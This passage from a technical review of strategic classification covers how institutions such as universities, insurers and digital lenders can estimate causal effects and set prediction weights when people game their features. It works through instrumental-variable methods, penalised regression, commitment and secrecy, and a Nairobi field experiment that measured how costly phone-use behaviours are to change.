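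| Posted rule (grades, car) | Average rise in grades | Average rise in car | Average rise in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

Putting half a point more weight on grades raises both grades and success by 0.05, so each unit of grades adds one unit of success. Putting half a point more weight on the car raises the car feature by 0.5 but leaves success unchanged, so the car doesn't contribute to success (own calculation). The university doesn't need to measure background, because background cancels in the comparison.

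Harris and colleagues do the same thing with regressions, so that any number of rules can be used. The method is a version of *two-stage least squares*:

1. Regress each feature on the weights in the posted rule, with an intercept. The slopes form a matrix Ω, which estimates how far a unit of weight moves each feature on average. Here Ω has 0.1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
2. Regress the outcome on the same weights, again with an intercept. The slopes form a vector, here (0.1, 0), which estimates Ωβ\*.
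3. Multiply that vector by the inverse of Ω. The result is (1, 0), the true coefficients.

With m features, the university has to post at least m + 1 rules that differ in enough directions, or the regressions have no unique solution. The rules can vary a little around one the university considers reasonable. The method also works on historical records, provided that past rules varied independently of background.

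Harris and colleagues assume that agents know the rule and respond rationally, and they warn that users should check this before trusting the estimates. But their formula for the estimation error suggests that agents' mistakes do limited harm, because hidden contributions enter it only through their correlation with the posted rule, regardless of how agents respond. Applicants who misread a randomly drawn rule change their features by a different amount, and the feature regression measures that amount. The method still requires a linear outcome and the three conditions.

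Some organisations may already produce the random variation they need. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) study recommendation systems and chatbots, which choose what to show partly at random. They treat each choice as a small experiment that can identify the effects of content features if the operator logs two extra pieces of information. Their setting has users rather than agents gaming a score, but identification still comes from random variation. Closer to admissions, *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Munro on allocating treatments to strategic agents. Munro allows randomised policies and develops a sequential experiment.

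### A costly feature makes a weak instrument

When the university draws each weight independently, with variance s², Harris and colleagues bound the combined error of the estimated coefficients. For a large number of agents T, and leaving out numerical factors and terms that fade as T grows, the error is at most about

Rσ√(m log(m/δ)) / (q s² √T),

with probability at least 1 − 6δ. The symbols have these meanings:

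- R is the largest weight a rule may carry.
- σ measures how much the hidden contributions vary between agents.
- q is the smallest singular value of the average response matrix that Ω estimates. It says how far features move per unit of weight in the direction that responds least.

In the university example, q is one divided by the highest cost number, or 0.1. If the cost number for grades rose from 10 to 100, q would fall to 0.01 and the bound would be ten times as large. The university would need a hundred times as many applicants to bring the bound back to its original size (own calculation). If agents can't move some feature at all, q is zero and the guarantee disappears.

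Econometricians call an instrument *weak* when it barely moves the feature, which is what happens when a feature is hard for agents to change. With 400,000 applicants in each group of the table and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error would be 0.005 for the car's coefficient but 0.05 for the grades coefficient (own calculation). The bound covers all coefficients together, so one hard-to-change feature loosens the guarantee for the rest, although the estimate for the car stays precise in this example.

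With too few applicants, a weak instrument gives an answer that is biased as well as imprecise. If each group had 1,000 applicants, the average baseline grades of two groups would typically differ by about 0.06 by chance, which is more than the 0.05 produced by the change in the rule. Groups that happen to have better grades also tend to have better-off families, so some of the confounding that the method was supposed to remove remains (own calculation).

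To learn about grades here, the university has to get applicants to study, because it can no longer learn about them from applicants who rent cars. If each additional unit of grades takes the same effort, small variations in the rule won't get applicants to study. They rent cars under both (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), so switching between these rules doesn't change anyone's grades, and the instrument has no strength for grades.

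A learner can strengthen the instrument by varying the rule more, but then it treats similar applicants less alike. Harris and colleagues accept that random rules may seem unfair and leave the learner to decide how much variation is acceptable. If R stays the same, halving the spread of the weights quadruples their error bound, so the learner would need sixteen times as many applicants to restore it. This is pessimistic, because in a direct calculation like the one for the three groups, halving the differences between rules only doubles the standard error, so four times as many applicants would be enough (own calculation).

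### The admissions experiment

Harris and colleagues tested the method on simulated applicants modelled on a public dataset of 1,000 students. The data contain high-school grades, college grades, and scores on the SAT, an American admission test. In the simulation, a one-point rise in high-school grades raises the college average by 0.5 points, and SAT scores have no effect on it.

Applicants come from two groups. Before any gaming, the disadvantaged group averages 800 on the SAT and 1.8 in high-school grades, while the advantaged group averages 1,000 and 2.2. Background also affects college grades directly, adding 0.5 points on average for disadvantaged students and 1.5 for advantaged students. Disadvantaged applicants need more effort to raise either feature. In response to the rules, disadvantaged applicants gained about 36 SAT points on average and advantaged applicants about 91. For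 comparison, the paper cites an average gain of 46 points between the first and second time students take the real test.

Over 5,000 rounds, averaged across ten runs, least squares estimated that each 100 SAT points raised college grades by about 0.05 points. The true effect was zero, and more data didn't remove the error. The two-stage least squares estimate approached zero, and its error shrank at about the expected rate of 1/√T. A university that relied on least squares would have rewarded SAT scores, which in this simulation only signal a privileged background.

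The simulation was built to satisfy the assumptions, so the result checks the algebra but is not evidence about whether the real SAT predicts or causes anything. The simulation also used rules that no admissions office would post. It drew the weight on the SAT from a normal distribution centred on 1 but so wide that the weight was negative in more than a third of rounds (own calculation), which meant that a higher SAT score lowered the applicant's predicted outcome. With smaller adjustments to a sensible policy, the estimates would take longer to settle.

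### When the posted rule stops being a valid instrument

Independence fails if the learner chooses its rules in response to the applicants. Suppose next year's applicants come from better-off families, with an average w of 0.2 instead of 0, and the university reacts by raising the car's weight from 0.5 to 1. The average car feature rises by 0.7, of which 0.5 is a response to the rule and 0.2 reflects background. Average success rises by 0.4, of which 0.2 comes through better baseline grades and 0.2 directly from w. Even if the university knew that grades have a coefficient of 1, it would attribute the remaining 0.2 to the cars and give them a coefficient of about 0.29 (own calculation).

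Ordinary refitting doesn't always cause this problem. If each year's applicants are a fresh draw from the same population, last year's records are unrelated to this year's backgrounds, so a rule fitted to those records is still independent of them. If backgrounds drift over several years, say during a long recession, the rule drifts with them and the two become correlated. Refitting causes a different problem if it settles on a stable rule, because the university then posts the same rule every year and its instrument stops varying.

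Selection causes a problem even when the university draws its rules at random. In *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection*, Vo, Aadil and colleagues (2023) study a college that sees outcomes only for the students it admits. Even if the applicants under two rules are alike on average, the admitted students differ. In the example with hidden background, if the university admits the top half of each group, admitted students have an average w of 0.56 when the rule uses grades alone and 0.65 when it weights grades and cars equally, because the combined score is more closely related to background (own calculation).

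Vo and colleagues give conditions under which a single college can correct for this. One is that all applicants respond to a rule in the same way. Competition makes the correction harder. An applicant who wants to study either statistics or cyber-security responds to both departments' rules at once but can enrol in only one department, so neither department can work out from its own rule why its students have the features they have. Vo and colleagues propose a protocol that recovers the coefficients only if all the departments adopt it, and they conclude that someone would have to act as a benevolent regulator.

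Exclusion fails when effort changes a hidden cause directly. Shavit and colleagues' car-insurance example shows how badly this can mislead. An insurer predicts how safe each customer is, meaning how little she is likely to cost in accidents. It sees whether she owns a car, drives a minivan and has a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively she drives. The licence and defensive driving each have a true coefficient of 1, and the other two features have 0. Customers can do two things in response to a rule:

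- Buying a car adds 1 to car ownership and 2 to defensive driving, because owners want to protect their investment.
- Learning to ride a motorcycle adds 1 to the licence feature and takes 2 off defensive driving, because it gives people a taste for thrills.

If the insurer varied its rules at random and used the instrument method on the two features customers can change, it would estimate coefficients of 2 for owning a car and −1 for the licence, whereas the true values are 0 and 1 (own calculation). Each estimate combines the feature's own effect with the effect of the change in driving style that comes with it.

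More data can't separate the effects of a visible feature and a hidden one if the two always change together. In an example from Harris and colleagues, the two features are always equal, so coefficients of 1 on each predict the same outcome for every agent as coefficients of 2 on the visible feature and 0 on the hidden one. Harris and colleagues suggest that their model suits admissions, where family background is hard to change, and that Shavit and colleagues' model suits insurance, where driving habits are easier to change. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a test-preparation course might also teach a student to manage her time, and the method would attribute the benefit of that skill to her test score.

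*Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Effects in Strategic Equilibrium Systems* (2025) proposes another source of identification. It argues that strategic behaviour confounds the data but also gives them a structure, which a learner can exploit by modelling the equilibrium explicitly. The learner then needs the right model of how agents behave instead of random rules. That model is hard to get right, given the evidence that people misread rules and overweight losses.

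### Three aims that need three rules

The insurer might want its coefficients to be correct, its customers to become safer, or its predictions to be accurate. Shavit and colleagues use the example to show that there may be no single rule that achieves all three. For a numerical example, suppose the visible features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, and each unit of minivan driving is associated with 0.5 units of defensive driving, since many minivan drivers are careful parents. Half the customers respond to the rule, and the insurer chooses the best intercept it can. The prediction error below excludes noise and the part of driving style that no visible feature reveals.

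| Aim | Weights (car, minivan, licence) | Change in safety of those who respond | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct coefficients | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | 1.25 |
| Safest customers, with squared weights adding up to at most 1 | (0.89, 0, −0.45) | +2.24 | 3.53 |
| Most accurate predictions | (0.24, 0.5, 0.64) | −0.16 | 0.29 |

The correct coefficients reward people for getting a motorcycle licence, which makes them more dangerous drivers. The rule that makes customers safest rewards them for buying cars and penalizes them for having a licence, even though owning a car does nothing for safety by itself and a licence helps. The most accurate rule relies on minivan ownership because it helps the insurer identify people who already drive carefully, but customers who respond to this rule become slightly less safe than before (own calculation).

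When some causes are hidden, making customers safer is the easiest aim to reach, because the insurer doesn't need to know why an outcome changes. Shavit and colleagues' algorithm posts no rule for one group of customers, rewards a different visible feature in each of the other groups, and compares average outcomes. It needs one more group than there are visible features, and the groups can run at the same time. Here, among customers who respond, rewarding car ownership raises average safety by 2, rewarding minivans changes nothing, and rewarding the licence lowers it by 1, so the best weights are in the proportions 2, 0 and −1. The instrument method's estimates of 2 and −1 were misleading for the question it was meant to answer, but they correctly measure how safety changes when the insurer rewards each feature.

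Accurate prediction is harder, since the error may not be bowl-shaped. Shavit and colleagues have a method for cases where the rule fitted to ungamed data overestimates the effect of gaming on the outcome, as it does for this insurer. In the admissions setting, where nobody can change the hidden cause, Harris and colleagues use their recovered coefficients to calculate which small change in the rule would reduce the error. This requires that all agents convert effort into features in the same way. A calculation that ignores agents' responses can move the rule in the wrong direction.

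The insurer can't recover the correct coefficients while driving style stays hidden and changes with the visible features. Shavit and colleagues say that if it could record driving style, the true coefficients would serve all three aims at once. This is right for accuracy, but their own formula for the best outcomes multiplies the true coefficients by the matrix of agents' responses, so it favours features that are easier to change. If two meaningful features have equal true coefficients, but one takes ten times as much effort to change by the same amount, the true coefficients still weight them equally. The rule that raises outcomes most, for a given total of squared weights, puts ten times as much weight on the easier one. The two rules agree if the learner also subtracts agents' effort from the outcomes it tries to raise (own calculation).

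## How should a learner weigh features that it expects to be gamed?

Refitting takes years, and the rule it settles on may still reward cars. A university that expects gaming can allow for it when it first chooses its weights. The methods differ mainly in what the university has to know beforehand, such as how much money or effort gaming takes or which features cause the outcome.

### When the learner knows the costs

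Ordinary least squares fits a rule to the features people had before they saw it. The *strategy-robust* estimator of Björkegren and colleagues fits the rule to the features people would choose in response to it. Costs are quadratic. If person i has outcome y(i), baseline features x(i) and cost matrix C(i), the estimator chooses the intercept β₀ and the weights β that minimise the average of

[y(i) − β₀ − β·(x(i) + C(i)⁻¹β)]².

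The term C(i)⁻¹β is the person's best response to β. If people could not change their features, this term would be zero, leaving ordinary least squares.

The learner needs ungamed records with outcomes. It also has to know how hard each feature is to change, whether changing one feature makes another easier or harder to change, and how much people differ in gaming ability. The formula keeps the outcome y(i) fixed when features change, so the estimator treats every change as gaming. To allow for students who raise their grades by really studying, a university would have to include the effect of grades on success, which is one of the things it is trying to estimate.

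The strategy-robust rule had a loss of 1.94 at the first attempt in the simulation where refitting took a thousand rounds to bring the loss down to 1.96. Its weights were 0.50, 0.54 and −0.10, whereas least squares gives the easily gamed first feature a weight of about 3. But the rule did much worse than least squares on people who didn't change their features in response, with a loss of 9.2 compared with 0.27.

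Björkegren and colleagues then gave the estimator wrong costs, twice as high as the true ones and with no interactions between features. The loss rose to 10.8, far below the 3,961 of least squares but slightly above the loss from predicting the average outcome for everyone. Two refits from there lowered it to 4.4 and then 2.5. A learner with a rough idea of costs can therefore use the estimator for its first rule and correct that rule from the data, avoiding the worst rounds of refitting.

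It is safer to expect too much gaming than too little. In Frankel and Kartik's single-feature case, the best weight is 0.59, which gives an average squared error of 0.29. A learner that thinks gaming costs twice what it does expects too little of it, chooses a weight of 0.77 and has an error of 0.41. One that thinks gaming costs half what it does expects too much, chooses 0.42 and has an error of 0.37. The last two errors assume that the learner gets the intercept right (own calculation).

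### Ridge and lasso penalties

Many learners already shrink their coefficients to avoid fitting noise in small samples. *Ridge* regression penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients. *Lasso* penalizes the sum of their absolute values and sets some coefficients to exactly zero. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) works out when these penalties also limit the damage from gaming.

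In their model, moving feature k by Δ costs every agent c(k)|Δ|ᵖ/p, where p is greater than 1. With quadratic costs (p = 2), gaming raises each agent's score by the sum of β̂(k)²/c(k). If all features cost the same to move, this is the sum of squared weights, which ridge limits, divided by the common cost. When c(k) is 1 for every feature and p is very large, changes of less than one unit cost almost nothing and larger ones cost too much to be worthwhile. Everyone then moves each weighted feature by about one unit, which raises the score by about the sum of the absolute weights, the quantity that lasso limits.

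In both cases a heavier penalty reduces the overestimate. But a learner that knows how hard each feature is to change can correct the overestimate without the penalty. Since every agent's score rises by the same amount, the learner can subtract that amount from the intercept and leave the slopes alone. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, however, changing features doesn't affect outcomes. If applicants also study, the university should subtract only the part of the rise in their scores that exceeds the rise in their success.

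Ordinary ridge no longer matches when features differ in cost. To match, the penalty on each squared weight would have to be proportional to 1/c(k), which makes it ten times as heavy for the car as for grades. Among the tied rules (α, 1 − α), ordinary ridge gives (0.5, 0.5), while the cost-weighted version gives about (0.91, 0.09). The second result is close to the truth only because grades are the more expensive feature. If grades cost 1 and cars 10, the same method would give (0.09, 0.91) (own calculation).

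The match also fails when costs depend on the percentage by which an agent changes a feature, which Hennessy and Goodhart think is more realistic for financial statements. A firm with twice the revenue then overstates it by twice as much, so the error grows with the feature and the learner has to lower the slope instead of the intercept. With quadratic costs and a cost number of 1, the learner should lower a slope of 0.5 on clean data to 0.37. Agents then inflate the feature by 37 per cent, which brings the effective slope back to about 0.5 (0.37 × 1.37). No correction works for a slope of −0.5, because agents understate the feature more as the posted penalty on it grows, and their scores never fall by more than a quarter of the feature's true value (own calculation).

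Lasso can do particular harm because it chooses which features to drop based on how well they predict, not how easily people can change them. Björkegren and colleagues give an example in which it first drops the feature that is hard to game. Suppose, with similar numbers, that the university has no grades on file and uses two unrelated proxies, the car and the family's address. Both have a variance of 1, and the best fit on ungamed records gives the car a weight of 1.4 and the address a weight of 1. The cost numbers are 0.25 for the car and 2 for the address. Half the families have a gaming ability of 2, and the rest can't game at all.

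| Rule | Weight on car | Weight on address | Average squared error under gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on ungamed records | 1.4 | 1 | 69.6 |
| Same prediction for everyone | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Lasso with the best penalty | 0.32 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Address only | 0 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Ridge with the best penalty | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| Strategy-robust | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.7 |

Each rule in the table has the best intercept for its weights (own calculation). Even if the university tunes the lasso penalty on gamed data, the lasso keeps the car and drops the address. Ridge does better because it keeps both, but it shrinks their weights in proportion, so the car still gets more weight. In practice the university would probably tune either penalty on old, ungamed records, and so choose one that is much too small.

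A learner may also want to limit the effort agents waste on gaming. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a statistician who minimises prediction error chooses a smaller ridge penalty than a planner who also counts this effort. Raising the penalty slightly above its most accurate value barely reduces accuracy but saves every agent some effort. That effort gains the agents nothing overall, because the intercept cancels the rise in their scores, but any agent who stopped alone would fall behind. Averaging several models also reduces the waste. If two models each put a weight of 1 on a different feature, and both features have a cost number of 1, agents put 0.5 units of effort into gaming under either model but only 0.25 under their average (own calculation).

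### Responding less than the data seem to justify

The strategy-robust rule works best once people respond to it, but it is not stable, so the learner has to keep it even when the next regression gives different weights. Frankel and Kartik show why keeping it is hard, using an example small enough to work through in full.

Suppose half of all applicants are strong, with an outcome of 1, and half are weak, with an outcome of 0. Strong applicants always arrive in a good car, and a weak applicant can rent one for 0.3. The university sees only the car and uses it to predict each applicant's outcome. Raising the prediction by some amount is worth that same amount to the applicant, perhaps because the prediction sets the size of a scholarship. A weak applicant therefore rents a good car if the prediction with one is more than 0.3 higher than the prediction without one.

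| Rule | Prediction with car | Prediction without car | Weak applicants who rent | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to ungamed records | 1 | 0 | All | 0.50 |
| Refitted until stable | 0.5 | 0 | All | 0.25 |
| Best rule with commitment | 0.65 | 0.35 | None | 0.12 |

I calculated the numbers from Frankel and Kartik's formulas. Under the stable rule, everyone arrives in a good car, so the university learns nothing from the car and can only predict the average. Under the third rule, the gap is exactly 0.3, renting is no longer worthwhile, and the university can identify the strong applicants perfectly from their cars.

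The university then knows who is strong and who is weak, but must keep predicting 0.65 and 0.35. Once the applications are in, it could eliminate its error by switching to 1 and 0. If applicants expect it to do this, the weak ones rent cars and the information disappears. A learner that refits every year makes this switch automatically. The better rule therefore works only if something, such as a formula fixed in advance for several years, prevents the university from using what it has learnt. Frankel and Kartik also mention work by Ian Ball in which an intermediary decides how to combine features into a single score, and the decision-maker then uses the score as it likes.

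In this example, reducing the gap from 0.5 to 0.31 would achieve nothing, because all weak applicants stop gaming at the same gap. If they stopped at different gaps, each reduction would deter a few more of them. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always below the stable one in their main model, where gaming ability varies continuously. When gaming ability is unrelated to the baseline, the best weight is never less than about 79 per cent of the stable weight, however easy gaming becomes. Commitment can matter much more when gaming ability and the baseline are negatively related. In an extreme case, the stable rule is hardly better than ignoring the feature, while the best rule is almost perfect.

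One suggestion for a learner with several features is to reduce the weight most on those that are easiest to manipulate. If the length of someone's credit history is harder to change than the share of available credit they use, a credit score should rely relatively more on the history. A government that cares about the effort citizens waste on gaming should reduce the weights below the level that makes its predictions most accurate. But a learner that wants agents to raise a feature, as a university might with grades, has a reason to increase that feature's weight.

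### Using only causal features

A learner could use only features that affect the outcome, and so avoid estimating how hard each feature is to manipulate. Björkegren and colleagues compare this to a dogmatic belief that the included features are impossible to manipulate and the excluded ones take no effort to manipulate. Most features are in between. The argument for using only causal features is different if agents change them through real effort, because the outcome then changes too.

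*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* proves that a rule of this kind can make no errors at all. The outcome is pass or fail, and it depends on the causal features and a hidden cause. The theorem assumes that:

- The causal features and the hidden cause determine the outcome completely, with no further noise.
- The underlying score is continuous, and changing a causal feature in a given direction never helps some people and harms others.
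- The hidden cause matters only in a limited region, and anyone in that region can reach a certain pass through a change of limited size.
- The cost of a change is its distance, measured in one of the standard ways, and every agent can afford to cross the region.

The learner then sets the bar at the top of the uncertain region. Everyone in that region works up to the bar and really qualifies. Those too far below to reach the bar stay where they are and would have failed anyway. The rule still works with a larger budget, because the extra people who reach the bar also qualify.

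Suppose students succeed if their grades are at least 1, or at least 0 if they have support at home. Half of all students have support, and grades are spread evenly from −1 to 2. Families with support have a car value of 2, and the others have a car value of 0. Raising grades by one unit costs 10, and raising car value by one unit costs 1. The university could admit only applicants with grades of at least 1, or it could also admit those with grades of at least 0 and a car value of at least 2.

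| Applicant's budget | Error rate, grades only | Error rate, grades and car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0% |
| 2 | 13% | 13% |
| 5 | 8% | 18% |
| 10 | 0% | 27% |

With a budget of 1, the grades-only rule rejects many students who would have succeeded because they have support at home. The car identifies these students, since nobody else can afford to rent one good enough for admission. With a budget of 2 or more, students without support rent such a car, are admitted, and fail their courses. The grades-only rule becomes perfect at a budget of 10, which is enough to raise grades by the full unit needed to cross the uncertain region (own calculation). A university that knew the budget could raise the bar for cars to match, so the advantage of using only grades, the causal feature, is largest when the university is unsure how much applicants will spend.

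The paper's simulations show the same pattern. When agents' budgets were small, the most accurate rule still used the non-causal feature, but its weight on that feature fell as budgets grew, eventually to zero. Rules that used that feature did badly when agents had larger budgets than the learner had prepared for.

If chance also affects the outcome, the zero-error result no longer holds. The loss of a causal rule fitted to old records still has an upper limit whatever agents do, because the relation between causes and outcome stays the same. Part of that loss comes from ignoring the information that the proxies held about the hidden cause. A rule that uses the proxies keeps some of this information, but its loss has no upper limit.

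A demanding standard also makes applicants work harder, and under the paper's assumptions they are worse off in the short term when an institution starts to anticipate their responses. They can still gain in the long run if being accepted and then failing harms them enough, as when a borrower gets a mortgage and later loses the house.

To use this method, the university must already know which features are causes. Finding out takes experiments or gamed records, and the records alone can mislead it when background is hidden. Even a correct list of causes doesn't protect it against forged grades.

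### Letting the data decide what counts as improvement

Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, assume that the relation between features and outcomes in the old records still holds after people change their features. An applicant who moves from x to x′ then has the same chance of success as people who were at x′ all along. The fitted relation determines whether a change counts as an improvement and how large it is, so the learner doesn't have to sort features into causal and non-causal in advance.

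The learner estimates the chance of success from old records, calculates how each agent would change its features, and trains the classifier on the outcomes that the estimate predicts after those changes. This method requires the chance of success to rise with a weighted sum of the features, with no negative weights, and each unit of improvement in a feature to take a fixed amount of effort or money.

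A learner that can't estimate this relation well can still use a rule designed for pure gaming, which Shrivastava and colleagues prove does at least as well as one that ignores agents' responses. Suppose a university judges applicants on a single feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of success equals the feature, and applicants can raise it by up to 0.2. If applicants didn't change the feature, the best bar for admission would be 0.5. A university that expects gaming raises the bar to 0.7. If the changes are real improvements, the error rate is 27 per cent with the lower bar and 23 per cent with the higher one. If they are gaming, the rates are 29 and 25 per cent (own calculation). The higher bar produces fewer errors in both cases, so the university can use it without knowing which kind of change to expect.

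But the central assumption is false for a pure proxy. If the university has only cars on file, its records show that students with better cars do better, and the method would count every family that rents a better car as having improved. Shrivastava and colleagues say that the assumption suits skills and substantive credentials "rather than mere signals", and they leave causal models that separate improvement from gaming to future work. On census income data, their classifier had an error rate of 6.4 per cent, against 19.5 per cent for one that anticipates only gaming, but their experiments can't test the assumption because they used the estimated relation to simulate the outcomes after agents responded. The learner therefore still needs to know which features are causes, since the method in effect assumes that all of them behave like causes.

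### Keeping the rule secret

A learner might try to prevent gaming by keeping its weights secret. Björkegren and colleagues call this the industry approach, in which a firm hides its rule and updates it periodically as behaviour changes. The firm doesn't need to know anything about costs or causes, but its rule must stay secret, and European data-protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems. The firm also needs quick feedback. A social media platform may take years to learn that someone has gamed its ranking, and a rule can seem to work well until people suddenly discover how to defeat it.

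A partial leak can be worse than publication, because refitting fully corrects the predictions only if every family games by the same amount. Suppose the university sees only the car, whose value has a variance of 1 before any gaming. Half the families then learn the rule and rent a car that scores one unit higher, and which families learn it is unrelated to how good their children are. After a refit, the slope would fall to 0.8, and the car would no longer explain 20 per cent of the variation in outcomes that it used to explain (own calculation). The families who learn the rule may be the ones who can pay for advice.

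Secrecy discourages studying too, because applicants who don't know that grades count have less reason to raise them. Randomising decisions can also make gaming harder. Frankel and Kartik cite work by Braverman and Garg arguing that this can improve accuracy and reduce the effort spent on gaming. Björkegren and colleagues object that randomising defeats a main purpose of transparency, which is to let people know how an institution evaluates them.

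### When the learner wants the people who can game

Reducing the weight on a manipulable feature is a mistake if gaming reveals something useful, as it does in Spence's signalling model. Björkegren and colleagues suggest keeping features that are easy to manipulate for the people the learner is meant to select and hard for the others. Their estimator can do this if its estimates of how hard features are to manipulate capture how gaming ability relates to the outcome.

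Frankel and Kartik work out how much the learner has to value gaming ability before it should put more weight on a feature than the stable rule does. Suppose a firm hiring someone to run its website looks at how highly each candidate's own site ranks in searches. The ranking reflects the quality of the site and, if the firm rewards a high ranking, the candidate's skill at search engine optimisation. Quality and skill are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. In the simplest version of their model, the firm should reward the ranking more strongly than the stable rule would if optimisation skill makes up more than about 38 per cent of what it wants.

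If the firm values both equally, the stable weight is 0.59 and the best is 0.63, with an average squared error of 0.03. If candidates couldn't optimise their sites, the firm would learn nothing from the ranking about half of what it wants to know, and the error would be 0.25 (own calculation). The firm would want the opposite rule if it were choosing a site to recommend to customers, because optimisation skill would then be only noise.

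### What a low weight hides

If a learner puts less weight on a feature because it suspects agents will game it, agents have less reason to change the feature, and the learner is less likely to find out whether its suspicion is right.

This conflict is complete under the university's cost-weighted rule of about (0.91, 0.09). Applicants raise both their grades and their car by 0.09, so the two features stay equal. Scores and expected success also rise by 0.09, so the predictions are exactly right. But the new records lie on the same line as the old ones, so the university can't use them to separate the effect of cars from that of grades, however many applicants it observes (own calculation).

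When all agents have the same quadratic costs, several rules may fit the ungamed records equally well. The one that gives agents the least to gain from gaming moves them only in directions that the records already cover (own calculation). This protects the rule's predictions, but it also means that the learner learns nothing new.

The table shows how many applicants the university would need to estimate the car's coefficient with a standard error of 0.05. It assumes outcome noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and an archive large enough to establish that the two coefficients add up to 1.

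| Posted rule (grades, car) | Change in grades | Change in car | Applicants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.5 | About 500 |
| (0.91, 0.09) | 0.09 | 0.09 | No number is enough |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 10,000 |

The learner finds out more by giving the car no weight than by giving it a little, because applicants then raise only their grades and the learner can work out the car's coefficient from the archive (own calculation). The learner can't recover the coefficient this way if hidden family background also affects success.

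The university could keep using (0.91, 0.09) indefinitely, since it would see no reason in its predictions to change. But if car rental became ten times cheaper, the university would begin to overestimate each applicant by about 0.07. To find this out beforehand, it could post (0.5, 0.5) to about 500 randomly chosen applicants and keep the safer rule for everyone else. It would overestimate those 500 by 0.225 each unless it corrected the intercept, and their families would spend money on cars that do nothing for their children's success (own calculation).

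## What have experiments and records of real gaming shown?

Most of the figures so far come from theory, simulation or invented values for how hard features are to change. Björkegren and colleagues also tested their method on real people in Nairobi, offering them randomly chosen rules to measure how easily they could change the features a learner uses. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of that work, gives the fullest account. Non-experimental records cover welfare programmes whose rules became known, and the effects of language models suddenly making polished writing easy to produce.

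### Paying people to change how they use their phones

Digital lenders in Kenya base the amount they lend on how applicants use their phones. At the time of the experiment, about 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Some borrowers game these lenders. Bloomberg reported that one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

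Because financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, they worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to build an app that recorded over 1,000 features of phone use and paid people according to some of them. The participants were 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. Each Wednesday the app offered them a new challenge, which ran until the following Tuesday.

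In control weeks, the payment didn't depend on behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid for a single behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The researchers chose both the behaviour and the rate at random. Some rates were negative, so participants lost money each time they did the behaviour. Because the rates were random, people on high and low rates were alike on average, and differences in their behaviour could be attributed to the rates.

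The researchers then fitted the quadratic model, in which an agent moves feature k by β̂(k)/c(k). The table gives some of the estimated costs. Its last column, calculated for this report, shows what they imply for an average participant with ordinary technical skills who earns one US cent per unit.

| Behaviour | Cost number c(k) | Weekly increase for one cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
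| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.17 |
| Variation in texts sent from weekday to weekday | 28 | 0.04 |
| Average length of an evening call, in seconds | 19,761 | 0.00005 |

Texts were much easier to change than calls, and calls received were harder to change than calls made. Texts received were barely harder to change than texts sent, perhaps because people who send more texts get more replies. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), updated in August 2026, lists all the costs. The largest are hard to interpret, because a second of average call length is a different unit from a text and because the estimation method pushes a cost upwards when the data show little response. A cost of 19,761 means that the researchers detected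 almost no response, and its exact size has little meaning.

The estimates for single behaviours are also noisy. For example, participants sent about 25 more texts for each cent they were offered per text, with a standard error of 16. Taken together, though, the responses were far too large to be due to chance.

The participants' response grew roughly in proportion to the rate, as the quadratic cost model implies, although they reacted less to penalties than to rewards. Under the other cost model, an agent with a fixed budget and constant unit costs would respond equally to any positive rate, because it would spend the whole budget whatever the rate. But each challenge rewarded one behaviour, so the result doesn't show how people divide their effort when a rule rewards several.

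Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. Technical skill explained little of this difference, since people who called their skills advanced had only a 9 per cent advantage. The behaviours that were easiest to change on average also varied most between people once the app paid for them. Under these conditions, gaming a proxy shrinks its coefficient towards zero and destroys information.

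Some payments had side effects of the kind that Shavit and colleagues' effort matrix describes. Participants sent about four more texts for each cent the app paid per missed incoming call, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. About 95 per cent of the side effects were not statistically significant, as one would expect from chance alone, and the researchers set them all to zero.

Björkegren and colleagues tested whether people could guess the costs of changing behaviour without an experiment. They asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how much a typical Kenyan would change each behaviour for a given payment. The costs implied by these guesses had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs. For seven behaviours used in the rules for income and intelligence, the measured costs differ by a factor of about 100, but the guessed costs differ by a factor of about 1.5 (own calculation).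 In simulations, an income rule built on the guessed costs achieved about four fifths of the improvement over an ordinary rule that the measured costs gave (own calculation). An intelligence rule built on the guessed costs did no better than an ordinary rule.

### What it cost to disclose the rule

In the last part of the experiment, the app paid people according to what it predicted about them. One challenge offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as high earners based on their phone use. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a target, such as income, intelligence or marital status. They also randomised whether the prediction rule came from lasso or from the strategy-robust estimator, and whether the participant could see it. Those who could see the rule got its weights in plain language and a calculator to try out different behaviour. Each rule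 used at most three features.

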